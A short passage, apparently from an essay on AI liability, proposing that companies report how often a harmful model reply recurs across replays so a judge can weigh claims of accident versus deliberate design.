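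Companies could also report the replay counts before labeling the failure. In the hypothetical disposition case, the company might still call the failure an accident and the plaintiff might call it deliberate, but a judge could see from the counts that the harmful reply was not rare and that only one version tended to give it.
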